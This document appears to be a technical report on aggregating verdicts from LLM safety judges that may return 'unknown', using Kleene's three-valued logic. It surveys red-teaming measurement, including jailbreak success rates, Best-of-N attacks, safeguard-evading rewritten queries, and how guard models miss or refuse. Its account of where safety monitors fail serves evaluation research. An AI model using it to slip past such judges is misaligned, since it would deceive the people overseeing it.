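# Combining Safety Judges That May Answer "Unknown": Three-Valued Logic, Voting and Abstention

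## Safety judges, their verdicts and the unsafe rate they produce

A safety judge is a model or program that reads an AI system's output and returns a verdict on whether it is unsafe. Developers, academic researchers and benchmark organizations rely on these judges because one safety test can produce thousands of outputs, more than people can read at a reasonable cost. Often several judges read the same output as a panel, and the evaluator has to pick an aggregation rule, a function that turns their verdicts into one. This is fairly simple when every judge answers "safe" or "unsafe", but harder when a judge may also answer "unknown" or return nothing usable, because how the evaluator handles those cases can raise or lower the published result.

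Much of this testing is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. To judge outputs, 39 of them used specialized classifiers, 35 used general language models, 14 used keyword matching and 13 used human readers. Many used more than one method.

### What serves as a judge

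The crudest judge is a keyword rule. Wan and colleagues used a list of 37 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", and counted every response that contained none of them as a successful attack. If a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, this rule therefore counts the attack as successful.

A guard model is a language model trained to classify harm. Providers use guard models to filter live traffic, and researchers use them to score attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates two tasks for them: prompt moderation, which classifies what the user asked for, and response moderation, which classifies what the model answered, given that request. Only response moderation matters for an unsafe rate, and a guard model can fail to learn it. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) trained a guard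 on 478,532 responses and then tested it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it was mostly scoring the prompt. A second round of training, on 106,043 responses built around those failures, corrected this. The finished guard computes a probability of harm at each token (a word or piece of a word). Its developers chose the cutoffs that turn these probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict, which is "unsafe" once a single token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70.

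The last common kind of judge is a general language model with a rubric, a written set of criteria for the verdict. Some rubrics are a single line calling for a harm score from 1 to 5. Others are much more detailed. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reads the full record of an AI agent's actions and the final state of its environment, then checks them against a list of unsafe actions specific to that task. The distinction between these judges and guard models has become less clear. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that are fine-tuned for safety classification but take their policy from the developer when they are run.

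### From verdicts to an unsafe rate

The unsafe rate, called the attack success rate in attack tests, is the share of tested outputs that the evaluator reports as unsafe. A judge can distort this rate through misses, which are unsafe outputs it calls safe, and false alarms, which are safe outputs it calls unsafe. How much each kind of error matters depends on the base rate, the share of tested outputs that are truly unsafe.

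A judge with fixed error rates can overstate the unsafe rate on one test and understate it on another. Suppose a judge misses 20% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones. If 50 of a test's 1,000 outputs are truly unsafe, a base rate of 5%, the judge catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 safe outputs, so the evaluator reports 78 unsafe outputs, or 7.8%. On a harsher test with 300 truly unsafe outputs in 1,000, the same judge catches 240 and wrongly flags 28 of the 700 safe outputs, so the reported rate is 26.8% when the true rate is 30%.

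With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the share of unsafe outputs missed and *f* for the share of safe outputs that set off a false alarm, and as long as every verdict is definite:

reported unsafe rate = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*

The two errors cancel when *bm* = (1 − *b*)*f*, which happens at a base rate of *f*/(*f* + *m*). For this judge that is one sixth, or about 17%. Unsafe rates in real tests fall both below and above this point. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put risky Chinese-language queries to four recent models and found unsafe rates of 0.93% to 3.35% on the plain versions and 11.68% to 30.05% on versions rewritten to evade the models' safeguards.

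Because errors can cancel out, a bad judge can also produce a believable rate. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 outputs from two older Llama models under attack. One of the researchers had labeled 48 of the outputs (4.6%) unsafe. Four of the eight judges compare with those labels as follows.

| Judge | Misses (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
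| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's guard model) | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier (a guard model) | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (a content filter) | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 9 | 8 | 4.5% |

OpenAI Moderation produces an unsafe rate closer to 4.6% than Llama Guard 3 does, although it misses 35 of the 48 unsafe outputs and Llama Guard 3 misses only three. Part of the spread comes from different definitions of harm rather than error. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its misses were answers to misinformation requests. A single annotator's labels are also a weak standard, and the paper treats them as one reference point rather than the truth.

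### How unreliable a single judge can be

The worst recent result for a safety judge is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026). The study gave four open-weight models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, both directly and through several established attack methods. A first judge, StrongREJECT, screened the outputs, and human readers saw only those it scored as harmful. The readers graded 6,642 of these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. Only 1,437, about 22%, scored 3 or higher, so nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's harmful verdicts in this sample were false.

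The team then drew 2,746 outputs, balanced between harmful and harmless, and compared four other judges with the human labels. The judges' average accuracy was barely better than the 50% expected from guessing; the paper gives 57% in one passage and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the model under test. On directly prompted outputs, the HarmBench classifier scored as low as 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and as high as 58% for a larger Gemma model. Changing the cutoff did not make the judges reliable. For one of them, JailJudge, the researchers calculated the probability that it scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one. On outputs from the Llama model, this probability ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

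Errors on this scale can change which attack looks strongest. An attack called Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, up to 10,000 in this study, and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the results, so each extra try adds a chance of a false alarm. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

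The study's design makes the judges look worse than they would over a whole test. StrongREJECT's screening had already removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so the near-chance accuracy applies to the harder cases that remained. The design also gives no count of the unsafe outputs that StrongREJECT missed. The judges are older than the best models now available for judging.

Newer judges do better on other material. In *BARC-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 agent records. The reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, but they could see the judge's verdicts. In *DailySafe* (2026), which tests models in everyday conversations with images, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety decisions on 269 of 300 transcripts. Agreement figures like these are hard to interpret without the share of outputs that are unsafe,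 because if that share is 5%, a judge that calls everything safe is right 95% of the time.

Many judges still fail on adversarial material. Yang and colleagues ran seven guard models on about 35,000 responses to their rewritten queries. The guards missed between 36% and 77% of the unsafe responses, and their false-alarm rates ran from 3% to 69%. (The reference labels came largely from other language models, with experts auditing samples.) A stronger model does not necessarily catch what a weaker one misses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) collected ten harmful responses that a cheap commercial judge had passed with high confidence, and no frontier model they tried caught more than one. Ten hand-picked cases cannot give an error rate, but they suggest that some harmful outputs are hard for nearly every judge.

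### Why evaluators use several

A panel of judges is useful only if its members make different mistakes, and in practice judges disagree a lot. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, found low agreement between keyword, fine-tuned and prompted judges. Current models differ too. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), three judges marked about 23%, 16% and 11% of the same responses unsafe. They ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so any of the three might be good enough for ranking models, but none of them establishes what the unsafe rate is.

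All eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 outputs. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 truly unsafe outputs. If the eight had formed a panel, its verdict on most of the unsafe outputs in the test would have depended on the aggregation rule.

Mixed panels are already in use. *AILuminate* (2025), an industry benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, combines guard models and general language models in its evaluator. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, compared all ten possible three-judge panels from five candidates. The two most accurate panels each combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while panels with two models from one developer ranked lower. This fits the idea that a panel helps to the extent that its members fail on different outputs.

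### One proposition, three values

From here on, every judge assesses the proposition "this output is unsafe". A verdict is 1 for unsafe, 0 for safe and ½ for unknown, whether the judge was unsure or the request failed. The OR rule labels an output unsafe if at least one judge does, and the AND rule labels it unsafe only if every judge does.

The meaning of "AND" and "OR" depends on whether the proposition is "the output is safe" or "the output is unsafe". When every verdict is definite, "any judge calls it unsafe" and "not all judges call it safe" are the same rule. A programmer who lets an output pass only if judge 1 AND judge 2 AND judge 3 call it safe has therefore built the OR rule for "unsafe".

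| What the panel needs before it calls an output unsafe | Stated for "unsafe" | Stated for "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| One judge's alarm | OR | AND |
| An alarm from every judge | AND | OR |

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that supervises AI agents, joins two checks on an agent's work with AND, so the work passes only if both checks pass it. It proves that adding the second check, however poor, can never let more bad work through, and that the only possible harm is that more good work is rejected. In this report's terms, the theorem is about the OR rule for "unsafe", because work is flagged if either check rejects it, so an extra judge can add false alarms but never misses. Applying the theorem to the AND rule for "unsafe" because both are labelled "AND" would get the result backwards, since under that rule an extra judge can add misses but never false alarms.

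If every judge must answer safe or unsafe, "no judge called the output unsafe" is equivalent to "every judge called it safe". This equivalence fails once a judge can answer unknown. If a panel returns safe, safe and unknown, no judge has called the output unsafe, but not every judge has called it safe. Read literally, the two wordings now give opposite answers, and a rule that was complete for two values no longer covers every case.

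### The example panel

A fixed case makes it possible to compare rules on equal terms. The example panel is invented: its numbers are round figures for easy arithmetic, and nobody measured them on real judges. It has three equally good judges with these probabilities:

| | Unsafe (1) | Unknown (½) | Safe (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a truly unsafe output | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| On a truly safe output | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

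The judges are assumed to err independently, so once it is known whether an output is safe or unsafe, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's. The probability of any set of verdicts is then the product of the individual judges' probabilities. On a truly unsafe output, the first two judges return "unsafe" and the third "unknown" with probability 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.098. On a truly safe output, the same three verdicts have probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125. Real judges often make mistakes on the same outputs, so the assumption makes the panel look more reliable than it would be in practice.

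Each judge misses 10% of unsafe outputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. It also answers "unknown" on 20% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe ones, and these answers are neither misses nor false alarms until someone decides how to count them. The formula for the reported rate therefore has to change, because it treats every unsafe output that isn't missed as flagged. That would be 90% of unsafe outputs, but each judge flags only 70%.

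## What an "unknown" verdict can mean

The judges in the example panel answer "unknown" with fixed probabilities that don't distinguish between causes. In practice, evaluators give this verdict in quite different situations. *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for AI agents, includes a judge prompt that uses one label, "unclear", for three of them: the reference label is invalid, the record is out of scope, or the evidence is insufficient. A high count of "unclear" could therefore mean a badly built test or missing logs, and only the judge's written rationales would show which.

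Three questions help to separate the cases:

- Is there a fact that more information would reveal? If so, the evaluator can look for it. If not, somebody has to make a decision.
- Would another judge settle it? If not, a larger panel won't help.
- Is this unknown more likely when the output is harmful? If so, dropping the unknowns removes a disproportionate share of harmful outputs from the count.

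*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a distinction similar to the one in the first question. It separates questions with no agreed answer, which further detail would not help, from questions that lack a key detail. In one example of the second kind, a dog owner has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not stated.

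### The judge fails

The simplest cause of an "unknown" verdict is a server error. The output is available to judge, the error usually has nothing to do with its content, and retrying the request normally fixes it.

Refusals are harder to notice. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used a Claude model as a judge and found that it refused to score two of the six safety items in one benchmark, whatever the tested model had answered. The provider's interface returns a refusal as a normal response rather than an error, so the scoring program averaged the other four items. The same problem affected all eight of the project's earlier reports.

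A judge may also complete its answer in a form that the evaluator's program can't read. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) count these answers separately from refusals, because the judge did complete a response, while a refusal stops the process before any judgment. They tested 25 judges. On a task about medical passages, one Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of its calls and gave unreadable answers to another 22.4%, while most of the other judges refused none. Providers flag refusals with different codes, so a program that recognizes only one provider's code will report no refusals for the other providers.

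Asking a judge again doesn't always produce a missing verdict. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a judge failed to return 54 of 8,400 scores for an AI dental coach. Rerunning the missing items with random sampling turned off, as in the first run, left the same gaps. For another judge, the gaps clustered in longer prompts. A different judge or a better parser might have filled the gaps.

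Judge failures can also look like behavior of the tested model. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse biology questions, originally counted "non-responsive" answers as refusals. In a follow-up run, one judge labeled 58.1% of the answers non-responsive, while two others applied that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same answers. Many of the affected answers were long technical texts. *RefusalBench* dropped the label from its definition of refusal for that run.

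### The output is missing or incomplete

An "unknown" verdict can mean that there is no output to judge, because the tested system's server crashed or the provider's filter blocked the request before the model could answer. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) separates provider blocks, API errors and runs that produced no file before scoring. *BioDisclose* (2026) also records provider blocks separately from the model's own refusals, though its main analysis scores a blocked request as disclosing nothing. Crashes are probably unrelated to harm. Blocks are more likely on dangerous requests, but they show little about what the model would have written.

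A truncated transcript is different, because the missing part exists or can be generated again. Menezes and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, which cut off up to 32% of them, and then regenerated all the answers with a limit of 1,024. Another judge reading the same fragment would have to guess about the rest to give a definite verdict. This kind of unknown is probably more common for harmful outputs, since a set of instructions can be much longer than a refusal. The missing part can also reverse the verdict. For example, an answer may open with a disclaimer and then give the dangerous details anyway, and *BioDisclose* has a scoring rule for such answers.

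The same caution applies to an agent's logs. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) includes a warning in its judge prompt that an empty evidence log "is not proof of safety", because an empty log means only that an earlier filter found nothing to pass on.

### The policy has a gap, or people disagree

In other cases the judge has the whole output but no rule to apply. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts disagreements between AI annotators into three causes. "Operational failure" means that an annotator did the task wrong, such as by rating the prompt when asked to rate the response. "Policy ambiguity" includes cases where a response withholds a harmful answer but explains how to search for it. "Value pluralism" applies where values differ, such as on factual answers about sexual behavior.

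An "unknown" caused by a gap in the judge's policy can be resolved only by extending the policy, not by learning more about the output. A second judge with a different policy may give a definite verdict, but only under its own policy. Whether such unknowns point to harm depends on what the policy leaves out. A judge may also answer "safe" where its policy has a gap, which conceals the gap, as happened with OpenAI Moderation and misinformation.

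An "unknown" verdict can also mean that informed people disagree about a borderline case, even if the policy is clear. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts chosen as likely to divide them. Some of the disagreement varied systematically with the raters' education and their experience of toxic content. Adding raters would make the measurement of such a split more precise but would not remove the split. An evaluator can still set a cutoff, but doing so means choosing whose view counts. Extreme harm should rarely produce this kind of "unknown", because people tend to agree about it.

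### The judge contradicts itself

If an evaluator asks one judge the same question several times and gets both "safe" and "unsafe", the evaluator may record the combined result as unknown. This conflict is within a single judge, not between members of a panel. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured it for general answer quality, not safety. Two judges each changed their preference between two answers about 14% of the time on average. On many of the 29 questions the judges never changed their preference, but on one question a judge's rate of change reached 56%.

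A judge can also be consistent until the wording changes. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but a DeepSeek judge called this behavior unsafe, and did so again in three reruns. The judge switched to "safe" when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception clause to the front of the policy. Rerunning the identical prompt would not have exposed this problem. The correct verdict was never in doubt, so a better judge could have settled the case.

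The same paper shows why evaluators need to distinguish contradictions from failed answers. For a Gemini judge on clear cases, the measured effect of rewording the policy was 6.5% with unreadable answers excluded and 21.5% with them counted as changed verdicts.

None of these studies measured whether judges contradict themselves more often on harmful outputs. They might, if harmful outputs tend to be more complicated, but a judge could also contradict itself on harmless text that uses alarming words.

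### When a refusal is evidence of harm

A judge that refuses to read a text because the text is extremely harmful has failed, but its failure is informative. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three Claude models to screen 844 biological sequences, of which 482 were toxin proxies (stand-ins for hazardous sequences) and 362 were benign.

| Judge | Refused, toxin proxies | Refused, benign sequences |
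|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.3% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

A refusal from Opus is therefore a reason to suspect the sequence. Sonnet's refusals mean less, because it also refused more than a third of the benign sequences. An evaluator who discards all refusals loses this information and scores Opus on an unrepresentative subset of the sequences. But as Mahaboob Ali and colleagues point out, a correlation between refusals and hazard does not establish that the model recognized the hazard. Replacing the judge with Haiku would not have helped, because Haiku answered every time and cleared all 482 toxin proxies.

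The refusals that Menezes and colleagues found are not evidence about the output, though they look similar. Their judge refused the same two items for all six tested models, even though the models behaved very differently on a separate set of 218 harmful requests, where one refused 97.2% and another only 3.2%. The question, rather than the answer, must have triggered the judge's refusal. An evaluator can check for this by pairing the same question with a plainly harmless answer. If the judge still refuses, the prompt is triggering the refusal, which is therefore not evidence about the tested model.

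### When harm depends on who asked

A dosage answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected real ChatGPT histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge scored health conversations twice, first on their own and then with a profile built from what the user had revealed in earlier chats. The comparison covered 5,657 conversations and left out users with no usable history. About one in four conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk once the judge had the profile. Of those first rated high-risk, between 5.6% and 9.9% became low-risk, depending on the country. These are a model's risk scores, not medical outcomes. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), an earlier study with invented users, also found that safety scores fell when the judge had the user's context, especially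 for vulnerable users.

If the user is real, this is a case of insufficient evidence, because the user's medical history exists and the evaluator may be able to supply it. Another judge without the user's profile would have the same problem. But many safety tests use invented prompts with no user behind them, so there is no medical history to find. The "unknown" then reflects a gap in the policy, and someone has to decide whether the policy protects an average reader or the most vulnerable reader likely to ask.

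The judge in the health study had no "unknown" option, so it gave a definite low-risk score when context was missing. The effect was largest for fitness advice, which had seemed to be one of the safest topics. The absence of "unknown" verdicts therefore doesn't show that the judge had enough information.

### Low confidence and mild harm

Low confidence is different from an unknown verdict. A judge that puts the probability of "unsafe" at 0.55 has assessed the output, whereas a judge that crashed has no probability to report. The evaluator can accept the 0.55 as a verdict of "unsafe", or record any probability within a set band, say 0.4 to 0.6, as unknown. Low confidence can also trigger a search for more evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge of factual answers retrieves information when its uncertainty passes a calibrated threshold. Retrieval helps when a missing fact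 causes the uncertainty, but not when the cause is a gap in the policy. Yes-or-no verdicts don't record confidence, so, as Bellibatlu and colleagues note, a judge can move from a confident yes to a hesitant one without any change in the record.

A middle grade of severity is also a definite verdict. On the seven-point scale in the health study, 3 means "somewhat unsafe", and a judge can be quite certain that an answer deserves a 3. The value ½ means "unknown", not "half harmful". Some labels blur this distinction. For example, the "controversial" label in Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard sits between safe and unsafe but covers cases where the verdict depends on context or opinion.

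Raters who differ by one grade of severity can reach opposite verdicts on safety if the cutoff falls between their grades. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), several people rated 225 prompts drawn from cases that a strong guard model had got wrong. When they disagreed, it was usually by one grade. But when the researchers reduced the grades to harmful or not harmful, agreement was only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

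### When the prompt produces the "unknown"

A judge's "unknown" may not reflect real uncertainty, even when the judge has read everything. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three lightweight commercial models 1,000 logic problems. The models had to decide whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises, and every problem had a definite answer. Half the problems came from FLD, a synthetic dataset, and half from FOLIO, a human-written one. The models answered each problem once with only "true" and "false" as options, and once with "unknown" added.

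| Model | Dataset | Correct without "unknown" | Correct with it | Answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

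Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. The same change had little effect on four-option multiple-choice questions, where the models picked "unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. A safety judge's question, with two definite answers and an "unknown", looks more like the format where accuracy fell.

The researchers then replaced "unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. One model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The wording of the option therefore matters little, but the uncertainty may still have been real, since an unsure model might also use whatever spare option it had.

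The rerun is better evidence. Ling and colleagues took the problems that the models had answered with "unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew roughly a third. But 66% is well below the 79% they scored on the full set without the option, so "unknown" tended to mark the harder problems. The models also chose "unknown" much more often on a separate set of problems where it was the correct answer. Abstention in this experiment was partly real uncertainty and partly an effect of the prompt.

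Neither repeating the question nor asking the model to explain its answer distinguishes the two meanings of "unknown". When asked three more times, the models answered "unknown" every time on 66.1% of these problems. When asked to explain, they cited the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. However, among instruction-tuned models in Google's Gemma 4 family, the larger ones answered "unknown" less often.

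The study did not test safety judges or the largest current models, so its percentages can't be applied to them. An evaluator can still use its method by rerunning the judge on the cases it marked "unknown", without offering that option, and comparing the forced verdicts with human labels. If the forced verdicts are mostly right, the abstentions understated the judge's ability to classify those cases.

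### The kinds compared

| Kind of unknown | Would more information reveal a fact? | Would another judge settle it? | More likely when the output is harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge refuses to read | Yes, the output is there to read | Sometimes, but a judge that answers may be wrong | Often, if the output and not the prompt triggers the refusal |
| Server error | Yes, and a retry usually suffices | Yes | Usually not |
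| Unreadable answer | Yes | Usually, and so may a better parser | Possibly, as failures can cluster in certain kinds of text |
| Tested system never ran | No, there is no output | No | No output to assess, but filters block risky requests more often |
| Insufficient evidence | Yes | Not from the same evidence | Probably, for truncated answers |
| Policy gap | No, somebody must extend the policy | Only by applying a different policy | Depends on what the policy leaves out |
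| Borderline case | No single fact | No, more judges only measure the split | Less likely for extreme harm |
| Judge contradicts itself | Yes, if the case is clear | Sometimes | Not measured |
| Prompt invites "unknown" | Yes | Possibly, and so may the same judge without the option | Not measured |

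## Kleene's logic: AND and OR when a judge does not know

A panel can sometimes reach a verdict even when one judge's answer is unknown. Under the OR rule, a single "unsafe" makes the panel's verdict unsafe, whatever a crashed judge would have returned. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene published a three-valued logic that extends this reasoning to every combination of NOT, AND and OR.

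With 1 for unsafe, ½ for unknown and 0 for safe, Kleene's tables come down to simple arithmetic:

- NOT *x* is 1 − *x*, which swaps safe and unsafe and leaves unknown as it is.
- *x* AND *y* is the smaller of the two values.
- *x* OR *y* is the larger of the two values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* points out that the same formulas describe ordinary two-valued logic. Kleene kept them and added ½ as a third value.

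| AND | 0 | ½ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **½** | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **1** | 0 | ½ | 1 |

| OR | 0 | ½ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| **½** | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a panel of any size, the AND rule takes the smallest verdict and the OR rule takes the largest. If three judges return safe, safe and unknown, AND gives safe and OR gives unknown.

Kleene's tables also resolve the conflict between the two wordings of the OR rule, "some judge calls the output unsafe" and "not every judge calls it safe", when the verdicts are safe, safe and unknown. For the proposition "the output is safe", these verdicts have the values 1, 1 and ½. AND gives ½, and NOT leaves it at ½. For "the output is unsafe", the values are 0, 0 and ½, and OR also gives ½. A programmer can therefore use either wording, as long as the program follows Kleene's tables.

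### Computations that never answer

Kleene's 1952 textbook, *Introduction to Metamathematics*, considers an algorithm that tests whether a number has some property. It answers yes for some numbers, answers no for others, and runs forever for the rest. No general method can identify the numbers for which it runs forever, so someone waiting can't tell a slow answer from one that will never come. Another algorithm therefore can't act on the third value, "undefined", which Kleene describes as "only the absence of information".

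This limits which tables are possible. Suppose an algorithm for "*Q* or *R*" returns "true" while the test for *Q* is still running. It had no information about *Q* when it returned that answer, so the answer must be the same whether *Q* turns out true or false. Kleene calls a table regular if it gives a definite result for an undefined input only when both definite inputs would give that same result. Of the many regular tables, Kleene's "strong" tables, shown above, are the ones that give a definite result wherever any regular table could.

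Kleene also proved more generally that if a computation of this kind returns a definite result from partly undefined inputs, defining the missing inputs can't change the result. An evaluator can therefore rerun a crashed judge without risk of overturning a definite panel verdict. The evaluator can also save money by stopping at the first "unsafe" under OR, or at the first "safe" under AND. If a rule ignores missing verdicts, however, a rerun can overturn its result. Given safe, safe and a crash, an OR rule that ignores the crash would return "safe", and a successful rerun could change that to "unsafe".

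Unlike Kleene's algorithms, a safety judge that fails usually returns an error or a refusal, so the evaluator knows that the verdict is missing and can use that fact. In the test by Mahaboob Ali and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's refusal to screen a biological sequence was a reason to suspect the sequence. Kleene's tables treat such a refusal as no information. An evaluator who wants to use it has to recode it as unsafe before applying the tables, but then loses the guarantee that a later answer from the same judge will leave the panel's verdict unchanged.

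### Filling in the unknowns

Kleene also used the third value to mean "unknown", for a proposition that is true or false although nobody has yet established which. Smith (2010), in *Many-Valued Logics*, turns this into a procedure that replaces the unknowns in a compound proposition with 1 or 0 in every possible way and works out the two-valued result each time. If all the results agree, the compound has that value; otherwise it is unknown.

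Take a panel that returns safe, unknown and unknown. There are four ways to fill in the two missing verdicts:

| Filled-in verdicts | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| safe, safe, safe | safe | safe |
| safe, safe, unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| safe, unsafe, safe | unsafe | safe |
| safe, unsafe, unsafe | unsafe | safe |

The AND column has the same value in every row, so the panel's verdict under AND is safe even though two of its three judges gave no answer. The verdict under OR is unknown because the value in the OR column varies.

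With any number of judges, OR returns "unsafe" if at least one judge does, "safe" if every judge does, and "unknown" otherwise. AND returns "safe" if at least one judge does, "unsafe" if every judge does, and "unknown" otherwise. Three judges can return 27 different sets of verdicts, and each rule returns "unknown" for seven of them.

The procedure fills in the verdict a judge would have given, and that verdict may be wrong. A definite result therefore shows that the missing judges could not have changed the panel's verdict, but not that the verdict is correct. Each judge's verdict also has to count as a separate proposition, such as "judge 2 finds this output unsafe", because if the unknowns all stood for whether the output is unsafe, the procedure would have to give them all the same value.

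This reading fits server errors and unreadable answers well, because the judge could have given a verdict. It fits less well when the policy has a gap, because no verdict is hidden and the filled-in value stands for a decision that the policy's writers haven't made. A definite panel verdict is still useful then, because it shows that the evaluator doesn't have to wait for that decision.

### When one unknown should spoil the rest

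*Introduction to Metamathematics* also contains "weak" tables, in which any unknown makes the whole compound unknown. They differ from the strong tables only where an unknown meets a definite value that would have settled the matter:

| *x* | *y* | Strong AND | Weak AND | Strong OR | Weak OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |

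The Russian logician Dmitry Bochvar arrived at the same tables in 1938 while working on a different problem. *Two Papers on Partial Predicate Calculus* (Bochvar, 1972), an English translation of the original papers, sets out a logic for propositions that are true, false or meaningless, to deal with paradoxes such as Russell's. Bochvar argues that a compound is meaningless if any part of it is, so joining a true statement to a meaningless one with "or" doesn't produce a true statement.

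The safety-testing equivalent of a meaningless proposition is a test item with no output to judge. Suppose the tested system crashes and the panel receives an empty file. Two judges detect this and return "unknown". The third is a keyword rule that returns "unsafe" because it finds no refusal phrases in the file. Strong OR then reports an unsafe output that doesn't exist, while weak OR returns "unknown". Weak tables also suit items with an invalid reference label. In both cases, the faulty item undermines every judge's verdict, including the definite ones.

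The weak tables don't suit a fault in one judge. If the first two judges have called an output unsafe and a server error stops the third, weak OR discards two good verdicts. A program can do this by accident, for instance if it waits for all its judges and abandons the item when one raises an error. An evaluator who expects faults in both items and judges can first check that each item is valid, set the invalid ones aside as void, and apply the strong tables to the rest.

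### Formulas for any number of judges

Suppose that each of *n* judges independently returns "unsafe" with probability *u*, "unknown" with probability *k* and "safe" with probability *s*, where *u* + *k* + *s* = 1. Under strong OR, the panel returns "safe" only if all *n* judges do, which has probability *s*ⁿ. It returns "unsafe" if at least one judge does, which has probability 1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Otherwise it returns "unknown", with probability (1 − *u*)ⁿ − *s*ⁿ. The results for AND are the same with "safe" and "unsafe" exchanged, along with *s* and *u*.

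| Rule | Unsafe | Unknown | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong OR | 1 − (1 − *u*)ⁿ | (1 − *u*)ⁿ − *s*ⁿ | *s*ⁿ |
| Strong AND | *u*ⁿ | (1 − *s*)ⁿ − *u*ⁿ | 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ |
| Weak OR | (1 − *k*)ⁿ − *s*ⁿ | 1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ | *s*ⁿ |
| Weak AND | *u*ⁿ | 1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ | (1 − *k*)ⁿ − *u*ⁿ |

If the judges have different probabilities, products replace the powers. For example, *s*ⁿ becomes the product of the judges' individual probabilities of saying "safe".

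On a truly unsafe output, the judges of the example panel have *u* = 0.70, *k* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.10. Strong OR therefore returns "unsafe" with probability 1 − 0.30³ = 0.973 and "safe" with probability 0.10³ = 0.001, which leaves 0.026 for "unknown". On a truly safe output, *u* = 0.05, *k* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.90. The full results are:

| True state | Rule | Unsafe | Unknown | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
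| Unsafe | Strong OR | 0.973 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Unsafe | Strong AND | 0.343 | 0.386 | 0.271 |
| Unsafe | Weak OR | 0.511 | 0.488 | 0.001 |
| Unsafe | Weak AND | 0.343 | 0.488 | 0.169 |
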